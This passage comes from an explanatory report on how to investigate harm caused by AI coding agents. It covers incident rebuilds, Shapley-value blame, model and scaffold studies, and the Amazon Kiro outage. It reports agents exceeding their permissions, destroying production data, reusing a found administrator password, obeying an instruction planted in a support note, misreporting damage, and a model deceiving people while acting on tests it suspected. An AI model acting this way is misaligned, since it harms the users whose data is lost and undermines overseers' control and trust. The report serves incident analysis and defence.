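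The replays didn't vary the conditions of the original test either. AISI's *Incident Report* describes those conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and believed this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The testers hadn't explicitly told the models not to deceive people, because they had assumed they didn't need to. To measure how much the faulty tasks mattered, AISI would have to replay the whole test with solvable ones.

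Anthropic's assessment likewise includes the open internet and the missing safeguards, but does not treat them as an excuse for the model. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Both positions are reasonable. Without internet access, the model could not have reached the maintainer, and with a clear prohibition it would probably have stopped. But in the replays it continued even when its context stated that it was about to target a real person, and that part of the failure is attributable to the model.

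AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tests to see whether other models would do the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Models can differ a great deal on one kind of task, even if their averages over many kinds of incident are close.

AISI and Anthropic disagree on why newer Claude models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have been better trained or more aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer models more often suspected that their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, was being tested, though Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The team therefore could not tell whether the newer models would behave as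 well in real work.

Conversely, a model that concludes that nothing in the rebuild is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI excluded the model from its main analysis of the incident. Anyone who rebuilds a deletion should search the reasoning text for both kinds of remark and report their frequency alongside the harm rate. If most of the harmless runs contain a suspicion of being tested, the rebuild has probably made the model look safer than it is.

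## Weigh the causes when several contributed

An investigator who reruns an incident with one thing changed at a time may well find that the model, the missing approval step and the access to production all made a difference. Assigning each a percentage of the blame is usually misleading, because the effect of removing one cause depends on which of the others are still there.

### A worked example

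Suppose a coding agent has a login to a production database and no approval gate, so it can run a destructive command without anyone checking. Its careless model attempts the harmful step in 40% of runs, while a careful model would attempt it in 10%. A gate would let a quarter of the attempts through. With access to production, the harm rates are:

| | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Careless model | 40% | 10% |
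| Careful model | 10% | 2.5% |

Without access to production, all four rates are zero.

The incident happened with the careless model and no gate, where the harm rate is 40%. Removing the access would lower that rate by 40 percentage points, changing the model would lower it by 30, and adding the gate would lower it by 30. These reductions sum to 100 points, although the rate can fall by only 40.

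The arithmetic is correct. The repairs overlap because the gate would stop many of the attempts that a careful model would not make. Once the gate is in place, changing the model reduces failures by only another 7.5 points.

Changing the model removes 30 of the 40 points of harm, or 75%. Reading the three effects as blame of 40%, 30% and 30%, because they happen to sum to 100, would understate that reduction as 30%.

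### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, produces shares that do add up. The calculation starts with no faults (a careful model, a gate and no access to production), then adds the three faults one at a time and records how much each one raises the harm rate. Each fault's share is its average increase over all six possible orders.

| Order in which the faults are added | Access | Careless model | Missing gate |
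|---|---|---|---|
| Access, model, gate | 2.5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Access, gate, model | 2.5 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Model, access, gate | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Model, gate, access | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, access, model | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Gate, model, access | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 17.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

In the first row, giving a careful model access behind a gate raises the harm rate from zero to 2.5%. Switching to the careless model raises it to 10%, and then removing the gate raises it to 40%. The three averages sum to 40 percentage points, so access gets about 44% of the blame, and the model and the missing gate get about 28% each.

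These shares might help two companies that have agreed to split a bill, but they don't predict what any repair would achieve. Changing the model would prevent 30 points of harm, not 11.25. The shares also depend on what the investigator treats as faultless:

| Baseline | Access | Model | Missing gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 17.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| The comparison model attempts the step in 30% of runs | 22.5 | 3.75 | 13.75 |
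| The comparison model never attempts it | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| The agent's job requires production access | None | 18.75 | 18.75 |

In the second row, the investigator changes only the comparison model. The model's share of the blame falls from 28% to 9%, although the incident is the same. In the last row, access is no longer a fault, so it gets no share. The other two faults split 37.5 points, and the other 2.5 points would remain even with a careful model and a gate.

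The scores also depend on how the investigator divides the faults. Suppose the investigator lists access as two faults, a login that can delete tables and a database that development shares with the live site, and the harm requires both. Access then gets 23.75 points in total instead of 17.5. A model developer could therefore shrink its share of the blame by dividing the customer's set-up into more parts.

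Researchers have begun to use Shapley values to analyse agent failures. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) considers two steps that cause a failure only when both go wrong. Repairing either step alone prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible, and their effects sum to about twice the failure. The Shapley value gives each step half the blame. This is reasonable when the steps are interchangeable, but a step can get half the blame even though repairing it would have prevented the whole failure.

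A more basic problem is that some contributions are negative. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) divides the losses of simulated payment agents into the effect of faulty messages, the gap between the agent's policy and a reference policy, and a remainder. The three parts always sum to the loss, but the agent's part was negative in 6.9% of episodes because the agent did better than the reference. The effect of the faulty messages can also be negative. Sharma therefore refuses to call any part a share.

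Sharma also tested 70 episodes in which either of two faults would have caused the loss on its own, which makes the but-for test fail. Repairing one fault at a time never identified the cause, but searching for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removed the loss identified it in all 70 episodes. The agents were fixed programs, not language models, so every rerun was exact.

### The same mistakes under different permissions

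*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* is the closest real-database study to the worked example. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) varied the model, the database product, the permissions and the backup, and kept the scaffold the same.

The first part of the study used no model. Scripts made 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or updating every row, on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Of the 21 that could be compared, only one had different outcomes across the databases. In that case, the script dropped a table inside a transaction and then rolled the transaction back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB had already made the deletion permanent.

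Kaya and colleagues then compared two safeguards. One was least privilege, based on each vendor's advice, which gave the agent a login that could change and delete rows but not drop tables. The other was a denylist, a filter that blocks statements matching dangerous patterns. The table gives the share of damaging cases that each one prevented:

| Mistake | Cases | Least privilege | Denylist |
|---|---|---|---|
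| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the structure of a table | 9 | 100% | 67% |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 25% | 50% |
| Updating many rows | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Wording a statement to get past the denylist | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The denylist's perfect score on updates is probably too high, since the same people wrote the denylist and the mistakes in the same week. Neither safeguard stopped the misdirected clean-up, because it used ordinary statements that the login allowed.

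Backups did much better. Without a backup, 17 of the 21 mistakes on PostgreSQL permanently destroyed protected rows, but none did with the vendor's minimum backup. Results were similar for the other three products. This confirms that the vendors' instructions work, but the test was easy because nobody had entered new data between the backup and the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the backup did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

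### The same tasks with live agents

In the second part, Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials with six small models on nine database products. The tasks included freeing disk space and cleaning up staging data. One record in 50 was protected, and a trial counted as a permanent loss if the agent wrongly deleted or altered any protected record that the database's own recovery features could not restore.

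With default settings, the four main models caused permanent loss in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials. Across databases, the rate ranged from 0% on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of database.

These rates overstate the damage to original data. In 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Most of those 215 trials used a task with instructions to remove everything not on a list, and the backup was not on the list. For original records alone, the rates ranged from 1.5% to 8.1% across models and from 0% to 11% across databases.

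Least privilege had very different effects on the loss of original records:

| Database | Default login | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 3.2% | 0% |
| MySQL | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| OpenSearch | 3.2% | 3.0% |

On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the restricted login could not run them. Many happened because the test kept production data in the database that every connection opens first, so a command meant for staging emptied production if the agent did not switch databases first.

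On PostgreSQL, the restricted login could still delete rows. About half of the losses there came from agents that obeyed an instruction planted in a support note. Agents also worked around the restriction in the disk-space task. When PostgreSQL blocked them from emptying or dropping a table, they deleted rows from it instead in 6 of 36 trials. The same happened in 8 of 36 trials on MySQL.

The effect of least privilege therefore depends on the database and on what the agent tries to do, so an investigator can't look up a single figure for it. The evidence for each database is also limited, because the 432 trials per setting cover only 12 tasks. When Kaya and colleagues compared results task by task, none of the differences in the table was statistically significant.

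Restricting a login can also push an agent to look for a stronger one. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. In 288 trials of the task they designed to tempt the agent, it never found the password, but it guessed administrator names in 127, and the databases refused every guess. Across all 4,032 trials with the restricted login, the password appeared in 106 and the agent used it in 24.

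One model, Qwen3.5-9B, accounted for 20 of those 24 cases and used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it appeared. In most cases, the agent was trying to make a requested change that its own login did not allow. The model, the restriction and the exposed password all contributed, and either removing the password or choosing a model that doesn't take it would have prevented these cases.

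Kaya and colleagues preregistered seven hypotheses, and four failed. They predicted that the same mistake would end differently on many relational databases. They also predicted that restricted agents would use the planted password in the task built for it, but no agent found the password there, so the task barely tested the prediction. The third failed prediction was that agents' reports would omit or misstate the damage in clearly more than a quarter of damaging trials. The figure was 23%, and most of those trials had no report at all. The fourth was that agents would obey planted instructions equally often on every database.

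Two of the three successful predictions, those about least privilege and backups, followed largely from the design of the test. For example, an agent can't change a table's structure through a login that lacks permission to do so.

The researchers funded the study themselves. They make LibreDB Studio, a free database tool, and also sell a commercial product. They disclosed that their tool relies on a database's own read-only features, so they had an interest in least privilege beating the denylist. The mixed results don't suggest that this interest shaped the findings, and the researchers published all the trial records. A bigger limitation is that they ran only small models on one laptop, so the rates they measured may not apply to the larger models in commercial coding agents.

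### When the model and the scaffold both change

Three other studies each tested several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 716 tasks in project folders that contained a hazard, such as a malicious file or a warning that the agent ought to notice. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 500 harmless requests and counted actions that the user had not authorised, such as deleting a credentials file during a tidy-up. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) made the largest comparison, testing 51 combinations of model and scaffold on 212 tasks with attacks or misleading information in the request or the files.

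The last column gives the model whose harm rate changed most between scaffolds:

| Study | Range across models in one scaffold | Range for one model across scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 54.7–84.7% | GPT-5.4: 39.2–60.7% |
| Qu and colleagues | 11.8–27.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 1.1–27.7% |
| Feng, Xiong and colleagues | 19.8–97.7% | GLM-5.3: 28.4–77.0% |

The rows are not comparable because the studies count results differently. Hu and colleagues leave out runs in which the agent made no progress. Feng, Xiong and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as harmful if the agent did harm in any run. Under that rule, an agent that does harm in 20% of runs would have about 59% of its tasks counted as harmful.

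Leaving out failed runs can also make a scaffold look safer than it is. In the study by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had its highest harm rate in a simple hand-written scaffold, with 54 harmful runs out of 100, and its lowest in one called Pi, with 29 out of 100. But safe runs rose only from 35 to 45. More than half of the drop in harmful runs came from a rise, from 11 to 26, in runs where the agent failed or needlessly refused.

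The full results from Qu and colleagues show why it is hard to call one model or scaffold the safer one:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of the three models in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI. An investigator who had tested only one of these scaffolds would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. OpenHands tends to stop and ask before it continues, so its low rates partly reflect an approval step, which the team did not vary separately.

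The wording of the request also mattered. In 76 of the scenarios, removing a passage that stated what the user had authorised raised Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8%. For GLM-4.6, the increase was 17.1 percentage points in those scenarios but only 2.6 in a broader set that also varied other features.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues describe a run that shows how a scaffold can change a model's decision. Codex's system prompt instructs the agent to keep going until it has resolved the request. A user asked the model Kimi-K3 to let people download support files without logging in. The reasoning text included a warning that this would expose customers' data, and the option of pausing. It then cited the instruction to work autonomously, and the agent published the change. In another run with the same model, scaffold and instruction, the agent stopped.

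Both the model and the scaffold's prompt may have contributed to that failure, and there is no sensible way to say how much each contributed to the decision. The useful experiment is to run the task many times with and without the instruction and compare how often it fails.

Other teams found similar interactions. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), attacks on the same model succeeded over four times as often in one scaffold as in another. *AgentS4D* (2026) reports that no scaffold was safest with all five models tested. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of mistakes. Grok-4.5 damaged correct work in 27.3% of cases in one scaffold and 43.1% in another, while GPT-5.6-Sol stayed between 48% and 50% in all four scaffolds.

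One possible explanation, from *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), is that the model mainly affects whether the agent recognises a risk, while the scaffold determines whether it can stop a risky workflow. If so, a better model helps little when the scaffold discourages stopping, and giving the agent a way to stop doesn't help if it doesn't recognise the risk.

How well a safeguard works can also depend on the model. Wang and colleagues tested some of their rebuilt incidents with safeguards that relied mostly on instructions or warning labels. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in none of 39 sessions and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 11 of 39. With technical limits, such as narrower credentials, the two models did about equally well. Such limits leave less for the model to decide, much as removing access does in the worked example.

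### Why studies disagree about the model

The three studies above found large differences between models, but models explained only 2% of the variance in the rebuilds by Wang and colleagues. Both findings can be right, because the share of variance that models explain also depends on the environments the researchers chose.

The worked example can show this. Suppose a study tests the careless and the careful model in ten environments without a gate, and only one of them gives the agent access to production. In that one, the harm rates are 40% and 10%. In the other nine, they are zero. A standard analysis then divides the variance as follows:

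| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Environment | 71% |
| Model | 3% |
| Interaction between them | 26% |

Changing the model cuts the harm by three quarters wherever harm is possible, even though the model seems almost irrelevant. The model's share would be 21% if five of the ten environments gave access, and 100% if all ten did. Nearly half of the rebuilds by Wang and colleagues produced no harm with any of the five models, so a small share for the model is not surprising.

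Kaya and colleagues had the same problem with their last successful prediction, that attempted damage would vary more between databases than between models. By their original measure, the range across databases was 4.1 times as wide as the range across models. But they compared nine databases with only four main models, and a larger group tends to have a wider range. On several of the databases, at least one model also struggled with ordinary commands. On the five databases that all four models could use, the ratio fell to 0.44, so the models differed more than the databases. The uncertainty interval (0.20 to 1.25) includes 1, however, so the two ranges could be equal.

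A small average difference can also hide large differences between cases. The three scaffolds that Hu and colleagues tested had average harm rates of 70.5%, 67.8% and 68.0%, but GPT-5.4's rate fell by more than 20 points between two of them, while Ling-flash-2.0's rose by 8.

The same thing happens with task success. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a Qwen model ran in two scaffolds on the same 570 cases. It succeeded only in the first scaffold on 75 cases and only in the second on 59. The overall success rates differ by less than three percentage points, but the choice of scaffold changed the result in nearly a quarter of the cases. The average difference is therefore little help in judging how much the scaffold mattered in an incident that resembles one of those cases.

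*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an analysis in which the choice of agent explained under 3% of the variance in outcomes, while the interaction between agent and task explained 7% to 23%. It also cites a contrary comparison, in which twelve models in one scaffold differed by 16.8 points and five scaffolds with one model differed by only 4.9. Both measured task outcomes, not harm. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tests compliance with banking rules, found only suggestive evidence that scaffold effects differ between models (p = 0.07). So interactions are common, but an investigator should test for one in each case rather than assume it.

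### Report each effect with its uncertainty

An investigator should report how much harm removing each factor would prevent, starting from the system as it was at the time of the incident. Suppose someone ran each version of the worked example 50 times and got these results:

| Change | Harmful runs | Harm prevented | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 50 | | |
| Remove production access | 0 of 50 | 40 points | 26 to 54 |
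| Use the careful model | 5 of 50 | 30 points | 13 to 45 |
| Add the gate | 5 of 50 | 30 points | 13 to 45 |
| Use the careful model and add the gate | 1 of 50 | 38 points | 23 to 52 |

The table needs a note that the effects overlap and should not be added up. In the last row, the two changes together prevent 38 points, less than the 60 you would get by adding their separate effects. The intervals also show that even after 50 runs, the size of each effect is very uncertain.

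These intervals cover only the randomness of repeated runs in one rebuild. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, repeating the same task with the same model gave the same result on permanent loss about 95% of the time, so the repeats added little information. *AgentS4D* calculates uncertainty by resampling whole tasks for a similar reason. To draw conclusions about other incidents, an investigator needs more rebuilds, not just more runs of the same one.

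The report should also separate the probability of the harmful action from the size of the loss, which at PocketOS depended on the backups. On Cassandra, agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials with default settings, but the database's automatic snapshots could restore all of those records. Someone who counted only permanent losses would conclude that the agents had behaved safely.

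How much is lost can also depend on how soon somebody notices. By default, ClickHouse lets users recover a table only within 480 seconds of dropping it. Kaya and colleagues tested recovery within seconds of the deletion, so their loss rate for ClickHouse would be too low for a team that found the damage the next morning.

Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size to get an expected loss would hide which repair is needed. A 40% chance of losing one hour of work and a 1% chance of losing 40 hours both come to 0.4 hours per run, but the team mainly needs to stop the agent from deleting things in the first case and to have a more recent backup in the second.

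## Write the finding and direct each correction to the party that can make it

A useful finding states who should make each correction and how to check that it works. Incident reports often conclude that "the agent had too much access". That may be true, but it doesn't specify what to change, and every company involved can read it as describing someone else's mistake.

### A form for the finding

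The finding usually fits on a page or two. It describes the event, lists the contributing causes, states what the investigators tested and what they don't know, and assigns the corrections.

Each cause needs two grades, one for the claim that the fault was present and one for the claim that it made the harm more likely. The evidence for one can be much better than the evidence for the other. Both sides accept, for example, that Replit's code freeze was only a soft instruction, but nobody can be sure that an enforced one would have saved the data. A simple scale is enough:

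| Grade | The fault was present | It made the harm more likely |
|---|---|---|
| A | Records from before or during the incident show it | Reruns with only this factor changed show a clear difference |
| B | Parties with opposing interests agree on it | The sequence of events leaves little room for another explanation, but nobody has tested it |
| C | Only one party says so | The argument is plausible, or the tests were inconclusive |

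The agent's own explanation earns no grade by itself.

This invented case combines features of several real ones. A theatre's developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in staging, and the agent empties the live booking database.

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | At 14:02 on 3 March, the agent ran a reset script with a production login it had found in a deployment file. This deleted 31,400 bookings. Staff restored all but 2,100 from a backup made on 27 February. |
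| Tests | The team ran a rebuild 30 times in each version. The agent emptied the production database in 14 runs with nothing changed, 9 with the user's rule restored to the context, 5 with another model and none with a read-only login. |
| Unknown | Who put the login in the deployment file, and why the backups stopped. The repository's history and the backup service's log should show both. |

The causes and corrections go in a second table:

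| Contributing cause | Present | Mattered | Who can correct it | Test of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: it ran the script without checking which database it would empty | A | A | The model's developer, by further training; the theatre, by choosing another model | Rerun the incident at least 30 times with the new model |
| Scaffold: it dropped the rule "ask before you delete anything" from a long conversation | A | C | The scaffold's vendor | Run a session long enough to trigger a summary, then ask for a harmless deletion |
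| Permissions: the agent could read a login that could delete production data | A | A | The theatre's administrator | Try to delete a dummy table in production with every credential the agent can reach |
| Environment: the backups had stopped without an alert | A | B, for the size of the loss only | The theatre's administrator | Block one backup on purpose and see whether an alert arrives |

The missing rule gets only a C for its effect because the difference between 14 and 9 harmful runs could easily be due to chance. The vendor should still fix the fault, but the theatre would be unwise to rely on that fix. A code-enforced approval step would be a better correction, and the team should test it in the same rebuild.

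Before trusting each test, the team should run it on the uncorrected system and confirm that it fails. If the dummy table also survives with the old login, the test can't show that the new login helped. The tests also need repeating after updates, and the model's developer can add the rebuilt incident to the incidents it reruns before a release.

Some corrections will take months, so the finding should include what the customer can do in the meantime. Only Railway could give its API an undo period for deleted volumes, but Crane could have revoked the token on the day of the deletion.

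### Four views of who is responsible

Many people feel that a capable model should have stopped, whatever access it had. The PocketOS incident supports this view, because the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task and guessed at the consequences. Wang and colleagues' sessions also support it, because warning an agent about the hazard just before the harmful step made little difference.

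An agent can't respond to a danger it has no sign of, and in most of the harmful transcripts Wang and colleagues analysed, no tool output had shown the hazard beforehand. Blaming the model also does little to protect the customer. Over enough sessions, even a careful model will sometimes make a destructive choice, and whether that choice destroys anything depends on what the agent can access.

A second view is that the vendor or platform that made the harm possible is responsible. Replit is the best example, since the dangerous access was its default, and one change to that default protected customers who had never heard of the problem. A vendor also learns from the incidents of many customers, each of whom may see only one.

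The difficulty with this view is that dangerous features usually have legitimate uses. Railway's immediate deletion, for example, was useful to customers who ran automated scripts. Platform defaults also don't explain the Supabase case, where the developer deliberately connected the agent to production. One test is whether the vendor's safer setting would have prevented the harm, given how the customer was using the product. The Supabase developer wanted the agent to change the live database, and so would probably have turned off a read-only default.

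Others hold users responsible for the access they give. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Grigorev accepted this about his own case, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". A Canadian tribunal took a similar view of Air Canada. Leung and colleagues recount that the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer 812.02 Canadian dollars in total.

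Air Canada, however, chose to put the chatbot on its website and knew its own refund policy. It is much harder to hold users responsible for access when they didn't know how far it reached, and Crane and Lemkin both say they didn't know. In a large company, "the user" may also be several people: one runs the agent, another defines the account role it uses, and a third decides that staff should use agents. Anyone who blames "the user" in a finding should specify which of these people could have prevented the harm.

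The fourth view comes from systems safety, the study of how accidents arise in complex organisations and machines. The psychologist James Reason described accidents as getting through gaps in several layers of defence at once, and some of those gaps open long before the final mistake. The physician Richard Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that serious accidents need several failures together, so singling one out as the root cause is wrong. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, where designers, managers and operators did not enforce the limits that would have kept the system safe.

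This view describes PocketOS better than the other three do. But if the finding is that everything contributed, every party can agree with it and wait for someone else to act. This problem arises in AI, where the model, the scaffold and the database often come from different companies. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, lists fragmented accountability across the value chain among the insights from its Athens discussions of serious AI incidents.

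Leveson's approach provides most of what a finding needs, because it examines what each party was supposed to control and why it didn't. The finding can then give each correction one owner and a deadline. It also helps to keep the list of corrections short. Grigorev's new laptop played a part in the DataTalks.Club incident, but buying a different laptop would not have protected the database.

The first three views are mostly about blame, which depends on what people knew and what they had promised. Assigning a correction depends instead on who can make the change and how many people it would protect. Some readers will blame Lemkin for carrying on after a warning sign, but that doesn't change who could separate the databases. Investigators can therefore assign every correction without deciding who is to blame.

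### Amazon's finding about its own agent

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an outage at the company's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. GeekWire summarises the report, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". One system was down for 13 hours.

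Amazon replied on its website that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

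Both descriptions can be true. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and the role it was using may have wrongly allowed the deletion. If so, both the choice and the permission pass the but-for test. In its published rebuttal, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro chose the deletion, and the *Financial Times* had included Amazon's explanation in its original story. Both claims get a C for presence on the scale above because one comes from unnamed employees and the other from Amazon, which sells Kiro.

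Amazon also argued that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. An engineer with the same role probably could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have done so, and "coincidence" implies that the agent had no effect on the probability of the deletion. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That claim would be more convincing with figures showing how often engineers and agents make destructive changes.

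Amazon's explanation, that the role had too many permissions, accounts for why the deletion was possible but not why Kiro's usual checks didn't stop it. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company says that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before any action. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes. The correction would depend on whether the engineer approved the deletion, someone had switched off the prompt, or the wider role bypassed the sign-off.

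Amazon's internal records could settle most of this:

| Record | Points to access or the user if | Points to the agent if |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's role and its history | The intended role would have blocked the deletion | The intended role would have allowed it too |
| Kiro's trace | The engineer asked for a deletion | The engineer asked for a small change and Kiro chose to delete |
| Approval settings and log | The engineer saw the command and approved it | Kiro didn't ask, or asked without showing what it would delete |
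| Reruns in an isolated copy, with the same role | Engineers and other tools delete the environment about as often | Kiro deletes it much more often |

The records may well support both explanations. If the intended role would have blocked the deletion and Kiro chose to delete without being prompted, the finding should include both the permissions and the agent's choice as causes. The finding would then matter to Kiro's customers, because fixing one role inside Amazon wouldn't help them and they may run the same agent under their own roles.

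Afterwards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. This is sensible because review can catch a bad change by a person or an agent, but for the same reason it doesn't show which cause mattered more. The label "user error" can also obscure management's role. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its engineers to use Kiro every week, and a senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". If they were, the managers who set that target should also receive the finding.

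Company denials also need careful reading. Amazon called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial therefore concerned which part of the company had the outage and left open whether an AI tool had contributed to one.

A similar dispute followed in March, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions. The deletion may have corrected an error or removed an embarrassing detail, and the two versions alone can't show which. An organisation that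 investigates itself can avoid this doubt by keeping its drafts and recording why it added or removed each cause.

Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that even in that one "the cause was unrelated to AI". But by Amazon's own account, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. If the engineer would not have made the change without the advice, the AI tool was a contributing cause. The outdated wiki and the engineer's decision to trust the answer were also contributing causes, and the weak containment made the outage larger.

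### Insurers and incident registries

Insurers need a finding to decide whether a policy covers a loss, and sometimes to recover the money from another company. For this purpose, Leung and colleagues proposed the CER framework in June 2026. It gives an incident three scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | What it measures | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, control boundary | Whether technical controls kept the agent within its limits | 0 | 0 |
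| E, evidence reconstruction | Whether retained records can establish what the system did | 2 | 2 |
| R, insurance response | Whether the customer has insurance that covers the loss | 1 | 1 |

A customer has reliably transferred the risk to an insurer only if all three scores are at least 2. A zero for C puts an incident in the "unbounded" category, no matter how good the evidence or insurance is. Instructions to the model don't count as a control boundary, and human approval counts only as a partial one.

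The zeros seem fair. The two scores of 2 for evidence look generous, because that level requires records retained and matched across the main systems. For Replit, Leung and colleagues infer from public accounts that such records exist, but those accounts don't establish which command deleted the data. They acknowledge that they had no confidential logs or insurance claims, and nobody has yet tested whether different reviewers would give the same scores.

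The identical scores also don't show how each agent got its dangerous access, which matters for corrections. Replit supplied the access by default, whereas the PocketOS agent found a token that the customer had stored. An underwriter may need to know only that both boundaries failed, but an engineer has to know why they failed in order to fix them.

The framework is more useful on records held by vendors. Leung and colleagues count it against a customer's control score if the customer depends on a vendor's logs without a contractual right to them. They recommend that contracts require the vendor to disclose model versions, keep logs and cooperate after an incident. The same clauses help an insurer that has paid a claim recover the money from the vendor, although a contract may also limit the vendor's liability.

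Registries collect findings so that others can learn from them, but they depend on what companies and reporters publish. The Agent Incident Registry of Kumar and colleagues gives each of its 487 records one of four causal roles:

| Causal role | Records |
|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 |
| The AI system was the target | 69 |
| A person acted on the AI's output | 36 |
| Someone only elicited a response | 2 |

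Under these definitions, the Kiro outage would probably count as an agent acting, and the incident in which an engineer followed the wiki advice would probably count as a person acting on AI output. Kumar and colleagues mark 113 of the causal roles as debatable. They classify the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without separate approval, but within a task the user had given it.

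The registry also assigns codes from a list of ten agent risks by OWASP, a software security organisation. One code is for unsafe use of a legitimate tool within the agent's privileges, and another is for abuse of identity or privileges. A record can have several codes, and 350 do, so the registry can attribute an incident to more than one cause.

The registry lists the agent's tool access as "unknown" in all 487 records, and in 390 it is unclear from the sources whether any safeguard worked, so nobody can use the registry to work out how often excessive permissions contributed to a failure. One coder made or settled the initial labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, checked them. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. A published finding with its causes and evidence would fill many of the gaps in the registry's records.

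### What European regulators can learn from a model's developer

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, sets out what developers who sign it will report.

The report must include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. Despite its name, the analysis can cover several causes, because it describes the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure of the developer's own safeguards. The developer must file the first report on serious harm to property within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. It can submit the root-cause analysis later, up to 60 days after the incident is resolved. If the developer lacks some of the information, it must note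 the gap in the report.

Most deletions by coding agents probably don't qualify as serious incidents under the EU AI Act. The Act limits these to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains these terms for a separate reporting duty, which covers high-risk AI systems rather than general-purpose models. Both duties use the same definition, so the draft is a useful guide to how regulators may read it.

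Under the draft, the seriousness of property damage depends on whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose, whether the damage is permanent, and how far the effects spread. The draft doesn't settle whether a database counts as property. Even if a database does count, the Replit deletion would be hard to call serious, because the rollback worked. PocketOS is a closer case, since its outage disrupted other businesses, but Railway recovered the data. A hospital's permanent loss of its patient records would be a much stronger case. The draft lists the loss of essential records that can't be reliably restored, such as patient data or financial transactions, as a sign that a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible.

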